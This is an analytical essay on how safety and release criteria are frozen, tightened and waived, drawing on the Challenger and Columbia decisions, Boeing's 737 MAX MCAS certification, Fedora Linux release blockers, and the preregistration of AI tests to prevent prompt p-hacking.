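1. At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol raised its concerns by telephone. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood the company to be recommending a delay and advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz did not hear it as a recommendation and did not call.
2. At 8:45 p.m. a larger group joined a second call. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. Joe Kilminster, who signed Thiokol's readiness certificates, said he could not recommend a launch.
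3. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against it.
4. At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without the engineers.
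5. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster faxed a signed recommendation before midnight.

Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He added that a 53°F limit might keep NASA from launching until April. He could not remember when he said this and doubted that anyone in Utah heard it, so it may not have influenced Thiokol's reversal. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

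### Was the objection fair?

Mulloy had reasonable arguments against the proposed 53°F limit. Thiokol had certified the boosters on 9 January without a temperature limit. After the cold flight of 1985, it had told Marshall that the next flight might suffer the same damage and that this was acceptable. The 53°F figure was the coldest temperature at which the Shuttle had flown, not one at which the seal had failed in tests. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and soot had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F. If any contractor could stop a launch by naming a new limit the night before, managers would have little use for the earlier reviews.

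The 24 successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they sound. A Shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would have an 8% chance of surviving 24 flights (0.9²⁴). None of the 24 had flown below 53°F, so they provided no evidence about a colder launch.

The participants also compared only the flights with damage, which had occurred across the whole range of temperatures. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found a strong pattern. All four flights at 63°F or below had field-joint damage, against three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of those 20 sank, which leaves 19 that engineers could inspect. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

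$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{23}{4}=\frac{35}{8855}\approx 0.4\%$$

The leak test could explain some of this, because all four cold flights had the 200-pound test. Among the 15 flights with that test, all four cold flights and two of the eleven warm ones had damage, and the probability of such a split by chance rises only to 1.1%. The Commission chose its dividing line after the accident, so these odds overstate the evidence somewhat. But NASA and Thiokol had the figures for all but the latest flights well before the call, and nobody had put them together.

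Thiokol's limit was not entirely new, either. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, argued during the break that the motor was supposedly qualified only from 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because hours of extreme cold would barely change the average temperature of such a large mass. The coldest test Mulloy could cite for the putty and O-ring together was also at 40°F. McDonald could see why Marshall questioned 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F. The joint was at about 31°F when Challenger launched.

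The Space Review, an online magazine, argues that NASA broke no temperature limit because it had none. It says the same was true of most American launch programmes, whose rockets descended from missiles built for extreme cold. But the lack of a limit doesn't show that anyone had tested the joint in the cold. James Thomas, the launch director, told the Rogers Commission that he would have expected the criteria to include a 53°F limit, and that he would not have launched below it had he known.

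Because the criterion was missing, some information also did not reach the people deciding whether to launch. On launch morning, the ice crew measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster and did not report it, because no criterion covered surface temperature. Late the night before, Mulloy and Reinartz had telephoned Aldrich about the rough seas, which an advisory criterion did cover. They told him that NASA might lose some parachutes, but did not tell him that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. Mulloy later explained that the O-ring issue did not violate any criterion or require a waiver.

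### Tightening and loosening

A rule against all late criteria would have excluded Thiokol's warning, which was correct. A freeze can let reviewers add conditions late without raising the stated risk of passing a bad candidate. The candidate must still meet the frozen criteria, so any candidate that passes with an added condition would also have passed without it. This holds whatever the reviewers' motives and whatever results they have seen.

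In the binomial example, reducing the allowed failures from 2 to 1 after seeing the result would lower the bad assistant's chance of passing from 11.8% to 3.7%. Late tightening also harms good candidates, because the chance of passing for an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would fall from 92.1% to 73.6%.

Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm a delay does. A hospital waiting for a drug, or a company waiting for a security fix, may suffer more from a false alarm than NASA would have from a postponed launch. Reviewers also have to check that a change only makes the criteria stricter. If they drop one criterion when they add another, some candidates that would have failed can now pass.

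Mulloy's worry about April concerned a permanent limit, but NASA did not have to adopt one that night. On the first call, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Managers could have postponed this launch because of the warning and decided later, through the normal procedure, whether 53°F belonged in the criteria. NASA eventually wrote temperature limits. Under the rules it summarised for the public in 2008, crews could not start fuelling if the average temperature over the previous 24 hours had been below 41°F, and the Shuttle could not launch after more than 30 minutes below a set minimum unless conditions allowed recovery.

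The two kinds of change also call for different standards of proof. Anyone who wants to loosen a criterion should have to show that the system is safe without it, but a credible doubt should be enough to postpone a launch. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening its managers tried to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. The next morning Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch with so much ice on the pad. The Rogers Commission found that Rockwell's recommendation was ambiguous and that the ice did not cause the accident, but it criticised NASA for appearing to demand proof that launching was unsafe.

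### Vaughan's account and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision* on the tenth anniversary of the accident, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* draws on it to re-examine the teleconference. She calls the process that led to the launch the "normalization of deviance". Engineers find something unexpected and treat it as a possible danger. They analyse it, conclude that the risk is tolerable and record that conclusion in a formal review. The next group then takes the recorded condition as normal and looks only for departures from it. The accepted damage can grow even when each decision looks reasonable and follows procedure.

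On Vaughan's account, Marshall's managers applied the programme's usual standards of engineering proof, by which Thiokol's argument looked weak, and were not knowingly gambling with the crew. Vaughan also stresses that information gets lost as it moves up an organisation. After the cold flight of 1985, for example, Thiokol's analysis ran to 18 pages and discussed temperature, but the version that reached Level I was one page and did not mention it.

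The main criticism, associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that Vaughan attributes to culture what is better explained by power. Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's management in July 1985 that a failed field joint could kill the crew. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, thought the company should ship no more motors until it fixed the seal. Neither man had come to see the damage as normal, but they could not stop a launch, and Thiokol's managers had reason to fear displeasing Marshall, their customer. Marshall also broke a written rule when it failed to report the launch constraint. Vaughan's account therefore explains the years of accepted erosion better than the night before the launch, when the engineers recognised the danger and their own managers overruled them.

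### Columbia and the waivers of 2003

Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, after insulating foam from its fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. According to Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003), the investigators studied waivers of requirements and the normalization of deviance in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counted 4,222 components in the two highest criticality categories, 1 and 1R, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without review. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* cites a *Florida Today* report that Columbia flew with twice as many waivers as Challenger. The article's figure of 1,672 is consistent with Challenger's total in 1986, since it is about half of 3,233.

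More waivers do not necessarily mean a more dangerous vehicle. When Marshall removed the R from the booster joint's criticality rating, NASA needed one more waiver for the same hardware, and its records became more accurate. A member of the Board told TIME that many of Columbia's waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. The age of the waivers is harder to defend, because engineers accept a risk on the evidence available at the time, and that evidence may no longer hold after ten years of flights, repairs and ageing parts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to provide it.

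In a recommendation reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the Board called for an independent technical authority, rather than the people responsible for launches, to have complete control over requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins", Stephen Turcotte, a Board member, said in a report by Warwick. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could still have imposed the 1985 constraint, but he would have had to persuade someone else to waive it. NASA later removed many of the old waivers. Wayne Hale, then the programme's deputy manager, said that the remaining ones would keep managers' attention on the real problems.

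## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design change after the safety assessment

Boeing's safety assessment covered an earlier, weaker version of the software involved in two crashes of its 737 MAX. Boeing therefore needed no waiver for the software, whereas NASA's managers signed waivers to keep flying the Shuttle even though they knew the seals were suffering damage. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Both times the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

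### How aviation law fixes the criteria

Before an airliner can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The rules the design must meet are called its certification basis. Under section 21.17 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Designation of applicable regulations*), these are the rules in force on the day the maker applies, plus any special conditions the FAA adds. The maker may choose to meet a newer rule, but must then also meet any other new rule that the FAA finds directly related to it.

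An application for a large airliner is valid for five years, unless the maker shows at the start that it needs longer and the FAA agrees. A maker that runs out of time must apply again or choose a later reference date, no more than five years before it receives the certificate. If it applied in 2020 and received its certificate in 2027, it would have to meet the rules in force in 2022 or later. The regulation includes no reason for the limit, but the effect is that engineers can work for years under the same rules, while a company can't file early to keep old rules indefinitely.

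A separate rule, section 21.101, governs changes to aircraft that already have a certificate. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) introduced the present version because makers were designing fewer new aircraft and repeatedly changing old ones. As FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) later put it, small approved changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. The maker must therefore show that the change, and the areas it affects, meet the rules in force at the new application date. But eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, which gives the text of section 21.101, allows older rules in three cases:

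- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical.

The five-year limit applies to these applications too, but a part that qualifies for an exception may only have to meet much older rules. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and some of the rules it had to meet dated from that year.

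The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, close to the five-year limit on Boeing's application. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, dates the first application to 27 January 2012, so five years would have ended 40 days before certification. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, gives 30 June 2012, which left Boeing almost four months to spare. A later reference date would explain the difference, though neither report says that Boeing chose one.

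### What MCAS did at first

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings to keep them off the ground, which meant the aircraft risked failing the FAA's handling requirements in tightening turns at high speed. The MCAS software corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side, but MCAS used only one.

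Aviation engineers class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and worse failures have to be rarer. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as minor and a more serious MCAS failure as hazardous. A hazardous failure may occur at most once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the system's failure rate by a 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system could then fail once in 10,000 hours and still pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and was not meant for this calculation.

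Boeing also relied on the pilots, assuming they would notice a fault within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees before they acted, which Boeing considered manageable. The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind these times. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much slower reactions, even to events the pilots expected.

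### The change during flight testing

Test flights then showed that the MAX behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to correct this.

| Version of the MCAS requirements | Range | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speed only | Boeing analysed its failures |
| Revision D, March 2016 | Low speed added during flight tests | None documented |
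| Revision E | Version in the certified aircraft | None documented |

Air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so MCAS had to move the stabiliser further. Press reports in 2019 put the limit at 0.6 degrees per activation in the original design and 2.5 degrees after the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review does not give these limits, but at the rate of movement it reports, MCAS would reach 0.6 degrees in 2.2 seconds and stop before the pilots were expected to respond. It would take 9.3 seconds to reach 2.5 degrees, so pilots who responded slowly would have about four times as much movement to correct as under the original limit.

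Boeing did not revise the assessment because it judged that high speed was the critical case, so extending the system to low speeds could not make the worst outcome worse. That is plausible if the stabiliser moves by the same amount at both speeds, because the tail has more effect in faster air. But the low-speed version allowed a larger movement, and an aircraft can speed up before the crew has corrected it. The wheel that pilots use to move the stabiliser by hand also becomes harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and the stabiliser moves further out of position.

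Boeing had also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots, busy with other alarms, reversed only 1.5, it would be 4 degrees out of position after four activations. Boeing's conclusion holds only if the crew corrects every activation almost completely.

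A third gap came from analysing only the worst case. For the angle-of-attack sensors, this was the loss of one sensor combined with a false reading from the other. That combination was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added the software. It never examined the milder case of a false reading from one sensor, which was more likely than two faults at once and which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

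The rule for derivatives did not expose this gap. Boeing had not changed the sensors from the 737 NG, and MCAS did not alter how they worked, so they counted as unaffected even though they could affect MCAS. Members of the review team recommended extending the rule to cover areas "affecting a change" as well as those affected by one.

### Who knew about the larger MCAS

Boeing did not update its certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had spread the information across several documents and given it to separate groups at the agency. The FAA had at first kept the authority to approve the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in that part of Boeing, and 45 worked in the FAA office that oversaw it.

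The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced two decisions to the morning of 30 March 2016. At 8:00, the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved the low-speed redesign. At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the Committee could not establish whether Forkner knew. Boeing had no formal process requiring its certification, operations and human-factors specialists to agree to the removal, and the FAA board that set training requirements never got a full account of the system.

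Boeing also had a warning about its reaction-time assumption. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the original version, which had no low-speed extension, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded the finding in internal documents from 2015 onwards but never passed it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

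Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money. At a meeting in 2013, employees feared that if they presented MCAS as new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser.

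### What Boeing disputed

According to both reports, the FAA did not understand how MCAS had changed, and the pilots' manual did not mention it. The Committee quotes Indonesia's accident investigators, who thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster. On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. A crew could therefore recover, but this one needed the third pilot's help. The captain then left that step out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it.

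Boeing disputed the accusation of concealment. In a September 2020 letter to the Committee, it argued that the 2013 team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. The Committee replied that the team had approved the whole plan, including the different description for outsiders. But the Committee conceded that calling MCAS an extension of Speed Trim was technically accurate, and that Boeing had described MCAS as new in some material for the FAA. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the manual was meant to give pilots what they needed to fly, without unnecessary system details. The Committee found it hard to say whether Boeing had intended to deceive or had shown poor judgment.

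Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the facts about the outdated assessment do not depend on the House report, because the international reviewers examined Boeing's compliance documents themselves.

Boeing and the FAA also maintained that the certification complied with the regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly agreed, finding that they had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new type certificate and which regulations applied to it. But its members asked the FAA to recheck compliance with three rules, on flight guidance, the flight manual and stall tests. Even with full compliance, the assessment would still have described software two revisions older than the version in the aircraft.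 An AI developer can create the same mismatch by testing one checkpoint and releasing another.

### Which step would have caught it

A configuration audit before certification could have found that the assessment covered Revision C and the aircraft contained Revision E, but Boeing could have answered that high speed was still the critical case. Change control would have mattered more, at the earlier point when the managers approved Revision D. Someone would first have listed everything that relied on Revision C, including the safety assessment, the certification plans, the pilots' manual and the training decision. The people responsible for each item would then have had to confirm in writing that it still held or reopen it. The FAA official who received Forkner's request that morning would have known about the redesign.

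Some of those people also need to be independent of the designers. At Boeing, each system team designed its system and assessed its safety, and the reviewers could not tell whether a separate safety group coordinated the work. Boeing also recorded its assumptions outside its main requirements database, with no clear way to check whether they still held after a change.

From the reviewers' recommendations, a proper re-assessment of Revision D would have included:

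1. A new hazard assessment for MCAS as a whole, covering every sensor it used, in each phase of flight.
2. Simulator tests of one false sensor reading with all the resulting alarms, flown by ordinary airline crews as well as test pilots.
3. Measured reaction times in place of the assumed four seconds, and tests in which the crew failed to correct the stabiliser fully.
4. A description of the change for the FAA's certification and training staff, early enough for them to influence the design.

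Updating the safety assessment alone might have achieved little, because Revision D could also have passed if Boeing had kept the same assumptions about pilots. In June 2016, after repeated MCAS activations had caused trouble for a test pilot, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser far out of position. That reply described the failure more than two years before the first crash, but Boeing did not reopen the safety assessment.

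The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors. The FAA appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the new version, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes.

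## Fedora Linux: published release criteria and a staged freeze

The Fedora Project, sponsored by the company Red Hat, produces a free version of the Linux operating system about every six months and makes its release decisions in public. Anyone can read its release criteria, its list of known faults and the minutes of its release meetings. By contrast, when Boeing's managers approved the low-speed version of MCAS, the FAA official who dealt with the pilots' manual did not know about it. A bad Fedora release does far less harm than a bad airliner, but the project's records show individual votes and waivers in unusual detail.

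### Criteria, tests and freezes

Each version has two milestones, a Beta for public testing and the Final release. The project publishes a basic set of criteria and additional sets for the Beta and the Final. Most criteria describe something that has to work. For example, a basic criterion requires a working way to create a user account, and a Final criterion requires the text editor to start and pass a simple test. A fault that violates only a Final criterion does not delay the Beta.

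Testers work through a standard list of test cases and enter the results in tables called test matrices. Some cases are mechanical, such as checking that an installation image is within its maximum size. A program called openQA runs others automatically, including an installation in Russian.

The Fedora Project freezes its stable repository, the store of approved software packages from which it builds the release, before the Beta release. It lifts the freeze after the Beta and imposes it again before the Final release. Developers can keep working during a freeze, but their new packages wait in a separate testing repository. Under the project's blocker procedure, a package can move to the stable repository during a freeze only if it fixes a bug with "blocker" or "freeze exception" status.

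Engineers use the frozen repository to build a release candidate, a complete set of installation images with a number such as RC-1.7. Project teams then decide at a go/no-go meeting whether to release it. The Fedora Project's *Fedora Linux Final Go/No-Go Meeting* (2025) lists three conditions: a candidate exists, no blockers remain, and the test matrices are complete. At the *F43 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2025), the chair polled the engineering steering committee, the release engineers and the quality assurance (QA) team before declaring the release "GO".

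### How a bug becomes a blocker

A user who finds a fault can propose it as a blocker through a web form. Developers, release engineers and QA staff review the proposals in a public meeting, usually on Mondays, and people can also vote beforehand in an online ticket. The reviewers decide whether the fault violates a written criterion. On 6 April 2026, they considered a background service that was not enabled on some computers (Fedora Project, *F44-blocker-review*, 2026). The criterion requires every service present after installation to start properly. They rejected the bug as a blocker because the service was absent rather than failing to start.

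An accepted blocker usually needs a fix in the installation image, though for some faults an update available on release day is enough. Audio faults rarely block a release because an update can repair them, but a user whose installer crashes cannot install updates. Similarly, an AI company can replace a faulty filter after release if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

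A few faults become blockers without a vote, including an image that will not boot at all and a desktop background reused from either of the last two releases. No other fault qualifies, and under the procedure "I think it is obviously a blocker" is not a valid reason for skipping the review.

### Freeze exceptions

A freeze exception allows a fix for a non-blocking fault into the frozen release. Unlike a waiver, it does not excuse an unmet criterion.

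The same groups judge these requests, weighing the value of the fix against the danger of a late change. The Fedora Project's minutes from spring 2026 include these decisions:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Installer that appears to hang near the end | Granted on 30 March, before anyone knew the cause | Highly visible, and an update cannot repair it; any fix must be safe |
| Two moderate security fixes | Granted on 6 April | Not serious enough to block, but worth including |
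| Fix for a package that failed to build | Refused on 6 April | Nobody gave a clear reason to need it before release |
| Error messages from a corrupted boot file | Refused on 20 April | Too late to change boot code for a cosmetic fault |

### Waivers for late and difficult faults

The project can waive a blocker if it was discovered late (proposed five days or fewer before the scheduled go/no-go meeting) or is too difficult to fix in a reasonable time. QA contributor Adam Williamson circulated a draft of this rule in August 2017.

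Reviewers must agree that a fault violates a criterion before they decide whether to waive it. They can consider how many users will encounter it, how much damage it does, whether someone could have reported it earlier, and how long the release has slipped. A waived fault normally becomes a blocker for the next milestone, or for the same milestone of the next version. The waiver therefore expires by default, unlike the Shuttle waivers that went ten years without review.

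The five-day limit could tempt someone to hold back a report until a waiver is possible. Reviewers can count a late report against a waiver, but only if they know the person found the fault earlier.

### The keyboard bug in Fedora 44

*Selecting a non-ASCII capable keyboard layout should automatically also select US English* (Williamson, 2026) reported a fault in the KDE desktop edition of Fedora 44. On first boot, a setup program asks for a keyboard layout. A user who chose Russian could then type only Cyrillic letters, digits and a few symbols, but account names need Latin letters. The program would accept only names like "_1234". The Final criterion requires the setup program to use the keyboard layout already configured for the system, and the installer had correctly configured both Russian and US English.

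Williamson noticed that the GNOME desktop edition had much the same problem. Fedora had been releasing it that way for some time, so he suggested that, for consistency, this bug should not block the release either. In Vaughan's account of the Shuttle, accepted damage became the standard in the same way. The reviewers made the bug a blocker anyway, on their second attempt.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
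|---|---|
| 16 March | Williamson reports the bug |
| 23 March | Reviewers accept it as a Final blocker |
| 30 March | They postpone a new decision, because a tester found that users who left the settings alone got a working system |
| 6 April | They accept it again, together with a second bug that left the layout screen with nothing selected |
| 16 April | The go/no-go meeting decides NO-GO, with four blockers open, and moves the target from 21 to 28 April |
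| 20 April | Testers have verified a fix for the second bug, and reviewers expect to waive the first |
| 23 April | The next go/no-go meeting waives the keyboard bug and approves the release for 28 April |

Before the 6 April meeting, the online votes were 1 to 0 against accepting the keyboard bug and 4 to 0 for accepting the second bug. The reviewers accepted them as a pair because a user who saw no layout selected would probably choose Russian, which would trigger the keyboard bug. Repairing the screen made users less likely to choose Russian by mistake but did not fix the keyboard bug.

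Fedora had already missed its early target of 14 April. Williamson (2026) announced that the first go/no-go meeting was cancelled because several blockers were open and nobody seemed to want to waive them all. On 23 April the participants waived the keyboard bug as too difficult to fix. KDE's developers, who write the setup program, had told them that a correct fix was not trivial and that they could not promise one in time. The minutes record agreement without a count of votes. They also list the waived bug under the second bug's number, the kind of clerical error auditors look for in a configuration audit. The waived bug's own page has the right number.

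In May 2026 the keyboard bug was listed as a Final blocker for Fedora 45. Linuxiac's *Fedora Linux 45 Delayed Again, New Release Date Set for November 3* reported that by 27 October only one accepted blocker, a fault in encrypted storage, was still open. Contributors had therefore fixed the keyboard bug, waived it again or decided that it no longer blocked a release.

Reviewers did not always separate whether a bug violated the criteria from whether to waive it. On some laptops, the screen went black when users had to enter their disk encryption password. At the Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting* (2026) on 16 April, participants split four to four on whether this was a blocker, or six to four in favour with the online votes. Four days later, the project's reviewers rejected it as a blocker, mainly because few users would be affected. But they also worried that there was "no clear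 path to a resolution" if they accepted it, which is a reason for a waiver. Because they rejected the bug instead of accepting and waiving it, it does not carry over to Fedora 45 as a blocker, and someone has to propose it again.

### How the final meeting chose a candidate

By 23 April the project had three release candidates. RC-1.5 was six days old. Engineers had built RC-1.6 and RC-1.7 the day before, both with the new Firefox 150 browser. RC-1.7 also fixed a flaw that let a local user run code as the administrator through PackageKit, a program that installs software. At the meeting, participants would first decide which faults were blockers, then choose a candidate that fixed them.

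Firefox 150 fixed 271 security issues, with no details given. Fedora's criterion forbids known security bugs of "important" or higher severity if an update cannot satisfactorily resolve them. In the Fedora Project's *F44 Final Go/No-Go meeting #2* (2026), participants did not know whether any of the 271 issues was that severe, but thought it more sensible to assume at least one was. They accepted both the Firefox and the PackageKit bugs as blockers, which left only RC-1.7.

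Because RC-1.7 was ready, this strictness did not delay the release. The participants took a different approach to a fault that had no ready fix. Someone had reported very late that the installer let users make certain disk partitions too small, which violated a criterion. The meeting accepted this as a blocker, then 26 minutes later waived it until the Fedora 45 Beta.

The meeting's participants were also flexible about the other conditions. Some advanced storage tests were missing because Red Hat had lost an employee, and nobody had tested installation alongside Windows 11. They judged the coverage sufficient, although the 2025 conditions call for complete matrices. They also counted a blocker as addressed once a fix was ready for testing, even if nobody had confirmed that it worked.

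That matters most for intermittent faults. One of the April blockers was an installer crash with 31 open reports. It happened unpredictably, even on affected machines. If the crash occurred in 10% of installations, 20 installations in a row would still succeed 12% of the time without a working fix. The reviewers had "fairly strong confidence" in this fix but acknowledged it was hard to verify.

Williamson chaired the meeting, led the review of blockers and had reported the keyboard and Firefox bugs. No official release engineer was present, so he and another participant approved the release instead. Mulloy combined similar roles at Marshall when he both imposed and waived the Shuttle's launch constraint. But about twenty people spoke at the Fedora meeting, and anyone could read the reasons for each waiver the same day.

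A schedule that allows for delay also makes it easier to vote against a release. Fedora 45 was first scheduled for 20 October 2026. Phoronix's *Fedora 45 Will Not Be Released Next Week* reports that the schedule included contingency dates of 27 October and 3 November. The release missed 20 October because no candidate was ready and 27 October because of open blockers, then won approval for 3 November.

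### Debian's stages and Meta's risk scores

Debian, another Linux distribution, tightens its freeze in steps. For its 2025 release, developers stopped large coordinated changes in March and made only small, targeted fixes from April. From May the release team had to approve changes to the most important packages and to those without automated tests, and from late July until the release in August it had to approve every change. Stopping the changes most likely to break other packages first leaves time to repair the damage, but the whole process takes almost five months.

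Meta used to freeze parts of its code during sensitive periods such as the holiday shopping week. In 2025 it described the Diff Risk Score, a replacement for some of these freezes. A language model trained for the purpose estimates how likely each proposed code change is to cause a serious failure in the live product. Engineers can release lower-risk changes during the sensitive period, while riskier ones wait.

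Meta reports that its engineers released more than 10,000 changes during one event in 2024 with "minimal production impact", but it doesn't say how many failures they caused. If each change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, 10,000 changes would cause ten failures on average, or one if the chance were 1 in 10,000. Scoring each change separately can also miss faults that appear only in combination, as when the larger MCAS movement was combined with an unchanged sensor.

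### What freezes prevent and what they cost

These cases provide little direct evidence that freezes reduce failures. Meta says its old freezes clearly improved reliability, but publishes no figures. Fedora freezes every release, so it has no unfrozen release to compare against. A fair comparison would also have to count failures in the weeks after a freeze ends, since the freeze may only postpone them.

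Fedora's records show that some fixes waited during the freeze. In March 2026, an update could leave some users with a black screen. Reviewers granted the fix a freeze exception because it was still in the testing repository, which is disabled by default on stable releases, so people upgrading to Fedora 44 during the freeze could hit the fault. Packages without an exception had to wait for the freeze to end, and each time the release slipped, they waited another week.

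A freeze also gives developers a reason to rush in unfinished work before it starts, and releases a backlog when it ends. Neither Fedora nor Meta publishes measurements of this bunching. Suppose a team normally makes 50 changes a day, freezes for ten days and then releases all 500 changes at once. If one of them reliably breaks the product, engineers can find it by repeatedly testing half of the remaining changes. This takes at most nine tests, compared with six for a normal day's 50 changes. For a fault as unpredictable as Fedora's installer crash, each test would need many repetitions.

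## AI test suites: registering them in advance and repairing them later

Fedora's freeze applies to the software, but AI researchers have also begun to freeze their tests by registering the questions, settings and pass marks before they run a model. In 2026 several groups did this publicly, while others found that well-known AI tests had errors in up to 42% of their problems.

### Registering a test before the model exists

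Preregistration protects a clinical trial because the data do not exist when the company writes its plan. But if a language model is already available, a researcher can try twenty prompts on it in an afternoon, keep the one that gives the desired result and then register that prompt as the plan. This is a form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole experiment and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can have tried prompts on that model before registering.

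They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model labels 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews should be 0%. In the other, a model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picks the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. A dishonest researcher would want a high figure in both, to claim that AI reviews are common or that a diet worked.

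Thomas and colleagues wrote 11 configurations, which differed in wording, sampling settings and whether the model received items one or ten at a time. A configuration produced a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. On 25 March 2026, after trials on existing models, they registered the datasets, configurations, thresholds and rules for unreadable answers. They also specified that the only future models to count would be general-purpose ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, excluding small and specialised versions. xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days later, was the first to qualify.

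Of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on the previous model, GPT 5.4, only one did so again on Grok 4.20. The researchers then ran five later models as follow-ups. Across all 20 models, a false result on one model disappeared on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

These false results were mostly small. Thomas and colleagues note that a diary result would need to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two did. Of the 184 usable diary results in their table, 44 (24%) reached 53%, compared with 27% of those that came straight after a false result. Picking the configuration that worked on the old model therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one. It helped more with the reviews, where 12% of all results crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that followed a false result. Prompts containing ten reviews at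 once crossed the threshold on three models in a row. Waiting for a new model removes much of the benefit of trying many prompts, but a lax threshold will still let false results through.

The researchers also added GPT 5.4 to their own list of earlier models after registering it, and they disclosed the change. GPT 5.4 had come out shortly before the registration. Adding it made their method look slightly worse, because the previous model would otherwise have been GPT 5.3, and all five of GPT 5.3's false results disappeared on Grok 4.20.

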